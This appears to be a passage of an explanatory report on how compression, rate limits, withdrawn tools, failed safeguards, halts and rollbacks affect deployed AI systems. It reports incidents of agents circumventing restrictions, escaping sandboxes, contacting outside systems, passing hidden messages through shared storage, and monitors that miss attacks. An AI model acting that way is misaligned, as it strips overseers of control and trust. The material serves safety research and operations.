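Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of evenly spaced values. In the version that Mishra and Mehreen use, the spacing, or step, is Δ, and the rounded weight is Q(w):

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2ᴺ

Q(w) = Δ × round((w − w_min) / Δ) + w_min

Here w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights, and N is the number of bits. Four bits divide the range into 16 steps, and eight bits into 256. Practical tools usually calculate a separate step size for each small group of weights, so that an unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser only within its own group. Kaya's standard 4-bit copies used groups of 64, and the extra numbers stored for each group raised the total storage to 4.5 bits per weight. Some methods also round activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it runs.

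Three families of formats appear in most of the experiments below. GGUF, the format of a popular program for running models on personal computers, has levels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, where the digit is roughly the number of bits. GPTQ adjusts a model's weights layer by layer to keep the rounding error small. AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the model's typical activity. Developers mostly use GPTQ and AWQ at four bits.

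Pruning removes weights, attention heads or whole layers that seem unnecessary, often by setting the smallest weights to zero. It resembles ablation, except that the developer tries to choose parts whose removal won't noticeably affect the model.

### Good text, fewer refusals

In a June 2026 audit of 51 combinations of model and format, Kadadekar found a compressed Llama model that still wrote well but whose refusal rate for harmful requests had dropped by 68 points. The audit covered six models with up to about seven billion parameters, in up to seven GGUF levels each, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ copies. Kadadekar scored every copy on text quality and safety, and labeled it a "hidden danger" if its quality was at most 2 points below the original's but its refusal rate had dropped by at least 10 points.

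Nine combinations met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it on quality. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. BERTScore, the quality measure in the table, estimates how close a text's meaning is to that of a reference text.

| Model | Format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
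| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A team that tests safety only when a quality test finds damaged text would approve all nine. The safety loss is a gray failure because the existing monitoring shows a healthy model. The same team would have caught the AWQ and GPTQ copies of another model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, because they lost quality and safety together.

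Kadadekar's audit found no rule for how much quality a copy can lose before safety suffers. It compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two moved together for some models and in opposite directions for others.

The milder GGUF levels changed refusal rates much less than GPTQ or AWQ did. At Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, the refusal rate scored by an AI judge moved by at most 3 points. The audit rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies and none at the other three levels. The largest changes were 16 points at Q2_K, 51 with GPTQ and 57 with AWQ. Kadadekar does not recommend skipping safety tests even for Q5_K_M.

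No human checked the labels. A second, stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge on 90 percent of them. All ten bad cases were still bad under its labels. The requests were single messages in English, so the audit does not cover long conversations or other languages.

### Why a quality check misses the loss

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, trace the problem to what quantization methods try to achieve. These methods usually minimize the reconstruction error, the gap between what a layer computed before rounding and what it computes afterward:

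E = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

W stands for the layer's weights and X for its input. Developers estimate this error on a small sample of ordinary text. Wee and colleagues, for example, used 128 passages from Wikipedia. Such a sample contains few if any harmful requests, so an error that affects only how the model handles those requests adds almost nothing to E. The quality check then also uses ordinary text, so it misses the same errors.

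*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding the weights of Llama 3 8B to four bits roughly doubled the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, from 10.7 to 21 percent, while its average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell only from 67.8 to 65.3 percent. Adding random noise to the weights instead, at the lowest level tested, made the model worse at predicting text than rounding did (a perplexity of 10.4 compared with 9.0) but less likely to fulfill harmful requests (14.7 percent compared with 21).

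If outputs on ordinary text are uninformative, the model's internal activity might reveal more. Kadadekar tried four internal probes on the AWQ and GPTQ copies and their originals:

- The model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply was no different in the dangerous copies.
- The refusal direction, a pattern of activity that other researchers have linked to refusing, stayed almost unchanged in every copy, including those that had largely stopped refusing.
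- Shifts in the model's confidence did not separate the dangerous copies from the others either.
- Neurons that respond strongly to harmful requests absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of copies that remained safe.

Kaya found a similar result with the refusal direction. Rounding shifted the models' activity along this direction, even in copies whose behavior had not changed. An internal signal for refusal can apparently remain while the model stops acting on it, or shift without changing what the model does.

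The wording of refusals was a better clue. Dangerous copies wrote longer refusals and opened them in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four such features into an index that flagged all ten dangerous copies and put 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. Some of this success comes from setting the index's weights and cutoffs on the same 45 copies. Using the index also requires sending harmful requests to each copy and examining the replies, which is most of the work of a direct safety test.

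Wee and colleagues instead change the quantization method's objective so that it pulls the compressed model toward the safety-trained original and away from the same model before that training. With both weights and activations at four bits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on a test of questions about safety, compared with 57.5 under the best standard method and 62.6 uncompressed. The test does not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. The procedure took 26 minutes instead of 22 for a seven-billion-parameter model and slightly worsened text prediction.

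Liu and colleagues modified the model before compressing it. A short round of extra safety training reduced the 4-bit copy's compliance from 21 to 9 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy by another 2.6 points. They also introduced a refinement step that tests the model under small random disturbances, which added 13 percent to the training time. This step left compliance at 9 percent but improved two other measures of compliance, so most of the gain came from ordinary safety training.

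### Copies that refuse as often, or more

Other studies find much smaller losses, sometimes in the same models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compressed Llama 3.2 1B with NF4, another 4-bit format. The share of 520 harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose by 0.4 percentage points. Kadadekar, using requests from the same collection, measured losses of 62 and 68 points for the AWQ and GPTQ copies of that model.

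Abbas and colleagues tested eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, and they attribute alarming results partly to faulty measurement. Many studies count refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers' first detector missed refusals from one family of models because they contained a curly apostrophe, and it missed others that began after a long preamble. Such errors are harmless if they are equally common before and after compression, but if compression changes how a model phrases its refusals, they look like a loss of safety.

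With a corrected detector, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at four bits. After adjustment against human labels, harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. That adjustment relies on 100 replies labeled by two people, who often disagreed at first. Results also varied widely. Compared with the original model, SmolLM2 1.7B's refusal rate was 18.5 points lower at four bits but 10.2 points higher at eight bits.

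Kaya found a larger increase in refusals at four bits. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45 percent and a 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at judging harm. An 8-bit copy showed no reliable change.

To find out why, Kaya isolated the rounding error, the difference between the rounded weights and the originals, and altered it in several ways:

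1. Shuffling the error, or replacing it with random noise of the same size, changed compliance by close to zero on average.
2. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of the effect.
3. Halving the error left text prediction almost unchanged but still reduced compliance by 5.8 points.

The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, not the size of the rounding errors. Two 4-bit formats alter a model differently, and one may weaken refusals while the other strengthens them. Kaya's Q4_K_M copy of the same Llama model did not shift. Such differences between formats would help explain why audits disagree, although Kaya tested only three small models and Kadadekar's requests were undisguised. An operator cannot work out the effect on refusals from the number of bits and has to compare each copy with its original.

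The choice of model may matter more than the choice of precision. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five uncompressed models refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of harmful medical requests, a wider range than any change that compression caused. Two of them still lost a substantial part of their refusals at four bits. Meditron-7B, one of the two, fell from an already low 10.2 percent to 7.3 percent, a relative drop of about 28 percent.

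Compression can make individual answers harder to predict even when the overall rates stay the same. Serving software often processes several requests in a batch. Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8(), a widely used 8-bit method, a model's answer could depend on which other requests were in its batch. In each of six models, the number of answers that changed when the batches were rearranged was between 57 and 119 percent of the number changed by compression itself. They traced this to the rounding of activations. Their 4-bit copies, which round only the weights, did not have the problem. A developer who tests a request on a quiet server may therefore see a different answer from the one a user gets at a busy time.

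### Pruned models and incoherent ones

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, zeroed the smallest 10 or 20 percent of the weights in most parts of six models and sent each model 100 harmful prompts. They conclude that pruning severely weakens safety, based mainly on the prompts that a model refused before pruning but answered afterward. But they also report the total number of changed verdicts, and subtracting the number of those prompts from this total gives the number that a model answered before pruning but refused afterward. The table gives the results for 20 percent pruning.

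| Model | Refused before, complied after | Complied before, refused after | Net change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 5 | −2 |

Three of the six pruned models refused more prompts overall than their originals, and with 10 percent pruning, none of the six refused fewer. The refusal counts are also doubtful, because the detector counted any reply containing a word like "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, even when the model complied and attached a warning. The evidence that pruning makes models less predictable is better than the evidence that it makes them refuse less. In two of the models, pruning 20 percent of the weights changed whether the reply was scored as a refusal on more than a fifth of the prompts.

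Compression can also damage abilities unevenly. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared copies of Qwen3 4B on 300 prompts per test. A plain 4-bit copy followed explicit instructions about as well as the original (82.3 percent versus 83.3), but it went along with requests to deceive someone 53.7 percent of the time, up from 42.7. Its success on everyday requests from real users fell by 8 points. On a broader set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 14.7 to 19 percent in the plain 4-bit copy and fell to 11 percent in a copy compressed with AWQ. These last two differences are only about a dozen replies each, so they could be due to chance.

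The smaller Qwen3 1.7B deteriorated much further. The researchers called a reply incoherent if more than 30 percent of its three-word sequences were repeats. The share of incoherent replies to harmful requests rose from 3 percent in the original to 42 percent in the plain 4-bit copy. The model's score on a coding test fell from 41.5 to 9.2 percent, but its score on a multiple-choice test of social bias fell only from 50.4 to 47.8.

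According to an AI judge, this damaged copy fulfilled 77.6 percent of the harmful requests, up from 56.7 percent. But 42 percent of its replies were incoherent, so the judge must have rated at least 19 percent of the replies compliant even though they were incoherent. Some of the apparent loss of safety may therefore be repetitive text that would help nobody. When a model becomes incoherent, a refusal test can overstate or understate its safety.

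### How rounding restores unlearned knowledge

Developers who make a model unlearn something usually change its weights very little, because they train in small steps and use a retain set to protect everything else. Rounding the weights to a lower precision can erase such small changes. For example, if a model's weights range from −1 to 1, unlearning might move one of them from 0.26 to 0.29. With 4 bits, the available values are 2 / 16 = 0.125 apart, so both numbers round to 0.25. With 8 bits, the spacing is 2 / 256, or about 0.008, and they round to different values.

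| Precision | Weight before unlearning | Weight after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 8 bits | 0.258 | 0.289 |
| 4 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Rounding to four bits can make an unlearned weight identical to the original. It can also enlarge a change that crosses a rounding boundary. For example, a weight that moves from 0.31 to 0.32 rounds to 0.375 instead of 0.25. Such crossings are rare when the changes are tiny compared with the gap between rounded values.

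Mishra and Mehreen measured how much the weights of Llama 2 7B changed when it unlearned a set of BBC news articles. About 83 percent of the weights did not change. The average change was 0.00003, while the 4-bit rounding step for the whole model was 0.268. After rounding, more than 99.9 percent of the weights had the same value as in a rounded copy of the original model.

This overlap is probably only part of the explanation. About 99 percent of the weights also matched at eight bits, yet *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that 8-bit copies behave much like the unlearned model at full precision. In a model with seven billion weights, the other one percent is about 70 million weights, each of which moved by at least one quantization step.

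Wang and colleagues add a geometric account. If ΔW is the rounding error, the unlearning loss afterward is approximately:

L(W + ΔW) ≈ L(W) + g·ΔW + ½ ΔWᵀHΔW

The slope g and the curvature H describe how quickly the loss changes as the weights move. The researchers found that the loss for forgetting lies in a narrow valley, while the loss for retained knowledge is much flatter. A small shift in the weights can therefore undo the forgetting while barely affecting the retained knowledge.

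They report that unlearned models kept about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge of the BBC articles at full precision and about 54 percent after 4-bit quantization. These percentages match the scores for word-for-word reproduction of the articles, averaged over four unlearning methods that used retain data. On questions about the articles' content, models unlearned with the same four methods kept 54 percent of the original's score before quantization and 81 percent after. A model retrained without the articles kept 52 percent, presumably because it could guess some answers, so by this measure unlearning looked almost ideal before quantization.

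The next table shows results for one of these methods, gradient ascent with a retain term. The scores measure how closely the answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 bits | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles, 4 bits | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Unlearned, then 4 bits | 50.9 | 45.8 |
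| Unlearned with SURE, then 4 bits | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Unlearned with the method of Wang and colleagues, then 4 bits | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Quantization brought the unlearned model almost back to the compressed original. It also nearly doubled the model's score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep, because it reversed the side effects of unlearning along with the forgetting. An operator who measured only usefulness would see a clear improvement, but Mishra and Mehreen warn that such a gain is a sign that unlearning has failed.

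### Unlearning that survives compression

SURE, a method from 2024, makes large changes to the parts of a model most closely tied to the unwanted knowledge, so that rounding cannot erase them. A newer method from Wang and colleagues simulates the rounding on about 0.1 percent of the weights during unlearning and changes only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Both methods reduce the unwanted knowledge to about the level of the retrained model. They also reduce knowledge the model should have kept, by 16 points with SURE and 9 with the newer method, compared with the compressed original.

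*Quantization-Robust Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also relies on larger changes, but makes them by training a low-rank adapter, a compact set of adjustments to the model's weight matrices, instead of spreading small changes over the entire network. The paper reports that forgetting survives quantization better with this method than with ordinary unlearning of all the weights.

Fang and colleagues tested KUDA, their method for separating the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep, at eight-bit and four-bit precision. Some scores fluctuated at four bits, but the forgotten knowledge did not consistently return. The main downside was some loss of general usefulness.

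Mishra and Mehreen's own remedy for this problem requires the unlearned model's raw output scores to differ from the original's by a minimum margin, which they expect to push the weights across rounding boundaries. They describe the improvement as substantial, but their results on the BBC articles do not support that. After 4-bit quantization, the model with standard unlearning scored 49.5 on knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget. The versions trained with the margin scored between 47.4 and 53.1, and the original model, also quantized, scored 54.4. Evidently, large differences in output do not guarantee large changes in individual weights.

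Rounding a model's weights can reverse unlearning, so a developer needs to repeat the forgetting tests on the compressed copy. A company that compresses its own models can do this easily, but a developer who publishes the weights does not know which formats other people will choose and can only test the common ones.

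## Rate limits, withdrawn tools and failed safeguards

An operator can restrict an AI system without changing its weights, by limiting who may use it, how often, for what, and with which tools. The model is still the one its developer tested, so it cannot lose refusals or knowledge through rounding or retraining. The risk comes from the rest of the system. Many AI systems now work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps and using tools such as web search or a payment service. A restriction can take effect between two of those steps.

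### Five kinds of correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five categories of measures a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after its release.

| Category | Examples | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking a customer, or serving only an approved list | The whole model, for everyone still admitted |
| Access frequency limits | A cap on prompts per hour | The whole model, until each user reaches the cap |
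| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering outputs, limiting autonomy, shortening the context window (the text a model can take into account at once) | The model, with some functions missing |
| Use case restrictions | Banning high-stakes uses, withdrawing tools | The model, for the remaining purposes |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market, cutting its power, deleting it | Nothing for customers, though the developer may keep a copy |

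Two of the listed measures change the model's weights: removing a dangerous ability through further training, and fine-tuning a narrower version for one application. The framework covers only models that the developer hosts, because anyone who has downloaded a model can ignore most of these restrictions.

O'Brien and colleagues intend developers to combine the measures. For example, an outside auditor might keep the ability to fine-tune a model while other users lose it. This flexibility makes testing harder, because the 16 measures short of shutdown can each be turned on or off independently, which allows 65,536 combinations.

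In one of their invented scenarios, a company caps the number of prompts customers can send each hour, so agents built on its model can run for only several minutes of each hour. The cap limits the agents' autonomy, although nobody intended it to. Customers complain, and the company raises the cap. Agents become practical to use, and some of them end up running a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The company then restores the cap, except for approved customers such as emergency services. This restrains harmful and harmless agents alike, and both stop wherever they are in their work.

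### A task cut off midway

Suppose an online shop has an agent refund 300 customers for a faulty kettle. For each customer, the agent reads the order, sends the refund, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. Each step needs one request to the model, and the operator caps the agent at 450 requests an hour. The agent finishes 112 customers with its first 448 requests. It uses the last two to read the next customer's order and send the refund, then stops before marking the order as refunded.

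The shop's records show no refund for customer 113, so if a new session starts from them an hour later, the agent will pay the customer again. The agent did nothing wrong in either session. Engineers who expect the interruption can prevent the error by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment service ignores a repeat, or by letting the agent start a customer's refund only if it has four requests left.

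When a tool fails, the agent may not know whether its action took effect. If the payment service does not reply, the agent cannot tell whether the refund went through, and trying again may pay the customer twice. Retries also add load. Brooker argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that they mostly make things worse in large computer systems, because overload often triggers them. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and 120 arrive. It rejects 20, and the senders retry those a second later, when another 120 new requests arrive. The service now receives 140 and rejects 40. After five seconds, 220 requests arrive each second, though only 120 of them are new.

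A common remedy is a circuit breaker, software that stops sending requests to a service once enough of them have failed. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, points out that large services usually fail only in part. If a database stores customers by initial and only the machine for A to H is overloaded, a breaker that trips also cuts off everyone from I to Z, while one that doesn't trip leaves that machine unprotected. An agent would likewise lose access to records that were still available if its software withdrew the database after several failures.

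Information can also go out of date while a tool is unavailable. OpenAI (2025) reported that a faulty code change on July 9, 2025 sharply raised errors in ChatGPT's search function for about 35 minutes. A person who sees an error message can come back later, but an agent might continue with what it found before the outage. If the kettle's manufacturer has since extended the recall to another batch, the agent will turn away customers who are entitled to a refund, and its replies will look as confident as before.

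O'Brien and colleagues include shorter context windows and forced session resets among their measures because a model that cannot recall earlier information is less capable. Losing that information may interrupt a dangerous plan, but it can also remove a safeguard that exists only as an instruction in the conversation, such as a user's instruction at the start not to refund customers who have already exchanged their kettle.

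### Handing the job to another model

Operators may also move a task to a weaker model when the usual one is unavailable, for example because capacity has suddenly fallen. On March 4, 2026, an internal scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued actions at once, temporarily reducing the capacity available to several models (OpenAI, 2026). Requests slowed down or failed for about 30 minutes, including some from Codex, the company's coding agent.

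*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents software for running agents on small models, which need shorter and simpler instructions. The software can shorten a prompt by 70 to 80 percent. It replaces wordy phrases, splits long sentences and removes repetition, and if the prompt is still too long, it cuts it off at the end of a sentence. The shortening is meant to preserve the meaning, but a job that began on a large model may have accumulated pages of conditions, and a cut could remove an important one.

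The replacement model also has to be good enough for the job. With this software, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 63 percent accuracy across 13 benchmarks, more than the same model scored without it. Those results are for complete tasks, and an agent that takes over a half-finished task must also work out what its predecessor did.

An operator's fallback model is often an older one, and it may be less cautious as well as less capable than the main model. Tests of the main model don't show how cautious or capable the fallback is. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. In coding tests that began from the same point, with text supplied in advance, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so 40 to 48 percent of the time. The tests were designed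 to provoke such behavior, so the rates are a poor measure of how often it occurs in everyday use.

### What agents do when they cannot go on

An agent that loses a tool can stop and report the problem, try again, look for a workaround, or make up the missing result. The most informative experiment would break a tool at a chosen step, repeat the task many times and count each response. Incident reports from developers are weaker evidence because they describe agents that looked for a workaround, but not how many others stopped and reported the problem. They are even weaker evidence about made-up results, because inventing a search result doesn't involve breaking into anything and would probably not trigger a security alert.

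Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that agents often look for other ways to complete a test when its target is offline or the task is impossible, which makes them more likely to act outside their permitted scope. The company now asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution before they give it to a model. An operator who withdraws a tool but leaves the task in place creates the same kind of impossible task. It would be safer to withdraw the task too, or to tell the agent that reporting failure is an acceptable way to finish.

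The wording of a restriction also matters. Anthropic recommends that operators write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which is a factual claim that may be false. In incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, testers told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

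That was only part of the explanation. When Anthropic later altered the record of one incident to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. In some of the incidents, the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers offensive actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

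Training seems to influence how an agent responds to obstacles. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited, or could exploit, to earn rewards without doing the assigned work. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. This is better evidence than an incident report because only the training differed between the two versions of the model. It suggests that a model rewarded for getting past obstacles may treat a new restriction as another obstacle to get past.

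Greater persistence has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks and given to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI said that earlier systems tended to stop when they met a sandbox or another limit, whereas this one kept probing. The effect of a restriction on one model may therefore not predict its effect on the next.

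### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic published more evidence on October 9, 2026. In most of the cases of unintended action that it described, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software
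- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- reaching data behind a fee or an access token, a code that proves permission
- getting around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in the summer. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

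The report covers cases that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that agents usually work around restrictions. Suppose agents meet 10,000 restrictions, stop at 9,990 and work around the other ten. If a company reports those ten cases and three unrelated ones, most of the reported cases involve a workaround, even though the agents stopped 99.9 percent of the time.

The summary of tests on Mythos Preview reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01 percent of its outputs. Most outputs probably never came up against a restriction, so the rate among those that did could be far higher. An operator would want to know how often an agent stops when it meets a limit, which can't be worked out from the reported rate.

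The October cases show that restricting one route does not necessarily change what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent whose web-fetching tool is limited still has the same assignment and any other tools it had before. Cutting the whole environment's connection, by contrast, closes every route that needs the network and does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Anthropic's response suggests that the company drew much the same conclusion. The drawback of that response is that tests without live web access provide less information about how an agent behaves on the real web.

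### Fail-open and fail-closed

A safeguard can fail while the model it guards keeps running. The safeguard fails open if the system releases the model's output without the check, and fails closed if the system holds the output until the check works again. These terms apply to monitors and permission checks as well as filters. Which is better depends on what the safeguard protects.

| Safeguard that fails | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
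|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Harmful replies reach users | Everyone loses service, including people with urgent and harmless requests |
| Monitor on an agent's actions | The agent acts unobserved, perhaps without a record to examine later | The agent stops partway through its work |
| Permission check | People and agents can use functions that an administrator had switched off | Authorized users lose tools they depend on |
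| Approval by a person | Risky steps go ahead without review | Requests pile up, as they did for Waymo's cars |

Suppose a filter is down for an hour in which the model writes 100,000 replies, ten of them harmful. Failing open releases all ten, while failing closed stops them but also withholds 99,990 harmless replies. Failing closed is the better choice if one harmful reply does more damage than withholding 9,999 harmless ones. That is very likely true if the harmful replies are instructions for making a biological weapon, and very likely false if they only contain a swear word.

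A real permission system can fail closed and open at the same time. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) reproduces a notice about a fault on October 2, 2025 in the controls that decide which ChatGPT features a business or university's staff can use. During the incident, which lasted about 21 hours, features including search, memory and the agent were missing for some users and switched on for others whose administrators had turned them off. An administrator could not have worked out from the settings page which features were available.

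A safeguard can also fail open when its monitoring detects a problem but its automatic shutdown doesn't work. On September 20, 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

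Failing closed helps only if the system detects that the safeguard has failed. It may not detect a gray failure, such as a monitor that keeps running but approves everything. Even a monitor that is working properly can miss many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Anthropic's test of its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts at detecting each one. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight every time. Failing closed would not have prevented these misses, because the monitor had not stopped working.

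Some companies compromise by letting a safeguard fail open for a short time and then fail closed. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags an agent's reasoning as dangerous, staff have to pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This avoids stopping work for every mistaken alert, but an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in that time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that close monitoring also takes about 20 percent more computing power during development. When Anthropic's newer classifier for test environments flags an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

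### Stopping some agents and not others

Operators often need to stop one agent in a group. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A narrow halt disrupts useful work less than a broad one, but it leaves other agents running in a situation that the halted agent helped to create.

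Suppose the shop divides its refunds among three agents: one sends the money, one marks the orders as refunded and one writes the emails. If the operator stops only the agent that marks the orders, the other two will keep working from records that are no longer updated and don't show that an agent has stopped. The payment agent may then go through the list again and refund the same customers a second time. Stopping all three agents would do less damage, as would a rule that each agent stops when one it depends on has stopped.

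Agents can also use shared storage to pass messages to one another. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that agents which were supposed to be separate had left one another messages in an internal store of software packages. Halting one agent in such a group would not remove the messages it had already left, and the others could still read and act on them. Anyone planning a partial halt therefore has to decide what to do with the shared files as well as the agents. By contrast, each of the Claude incidents from the summer involved a single copy of the model, with no attempt to coordinate.

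OpenAI responded to these events with a central halt system for its research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists the system with sandboxes and monitoring as a protection for models in development. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model, including training, testing and data processing, and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

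凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the procedure:

1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. It finds that the job does not, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions and may not see the change immediately. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. The check happens where the model runs, so a job can be stopped even if the researcher who wrote it did not include a way to stop it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. This rule applies to all research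 on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. Public services such as ChatGPT have separate emergency procedures.

The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. In the September incident, detection and acknowledgment took up to 18 minutes. With Control Room, a person who ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert could have ended the run after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Detection would have taken most of those 19 minutes.

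Large groups of agents can also take many actions in half a minute. The Japanese report mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on a famous mathematical problem. If each agent in a group that size acted once every ten seconds, the group could take 35,000 actions before the halt took full effect. Control Room stops what the model writes, so a program that an agent has already started might keep running unless a sandbox or another control stops it.

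### Halting in a safe state

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The Act does not define a safe state, so a provider has to define it for each use. For the kettle refunds, the state is safe when every customer who has received a refund also has an order marked as refunded. A button that stops the model immediately can leave customer 113 with a refund but no record of it on the order. Letting the model finish with the current customer before it stops would avoid this, but would be a bad choice if the agent had begun sending money to a thief.

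A provider could offer an ordinary stop that waits for the current transaction to finish and an emergency stop that does not. After an emergency stop, a program or person that does not rely on the halted agent must compare payments with orders and fix any mismatch before another agent starts. Without this check, the emergency stop would halt the agent but leave any mismatched refunds uncorrected.

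## Incomplete rollbacks and mixed versions

Operators usually roll a system back to an earlier version because the newer one has caused trouble. Ideally the rollback would be atomic, meaning that it takes effect completely or not at all, but operators can rarely achieve this with a large AI service. They update its servers in groups, often over hours, and until they finish they have a mixed-version fleet, in which some servers run the old version and others the new one. If the rollback stalls or leaves something out, the service can stay in a state that nobody planned or tested.

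### What has to go back together

Restoring a model's earlier weights is only part of a rollback, because other parts of the service may depend on the version the operator is withdrawing.

| Part left at the newer version | Possible result |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Instructions written for the newer model's habits steer a model with different habits |
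| Safeguards | A filter tuned to the newer model's mistakes misses the older model's |
| Tool definitions | The older model calls a tool in a format that the tool no longer accepts |
| Stored memory | The older model relies on notes that the faulty version wrote |
| Caches | Users still receive saved answers from the withdrawn version |

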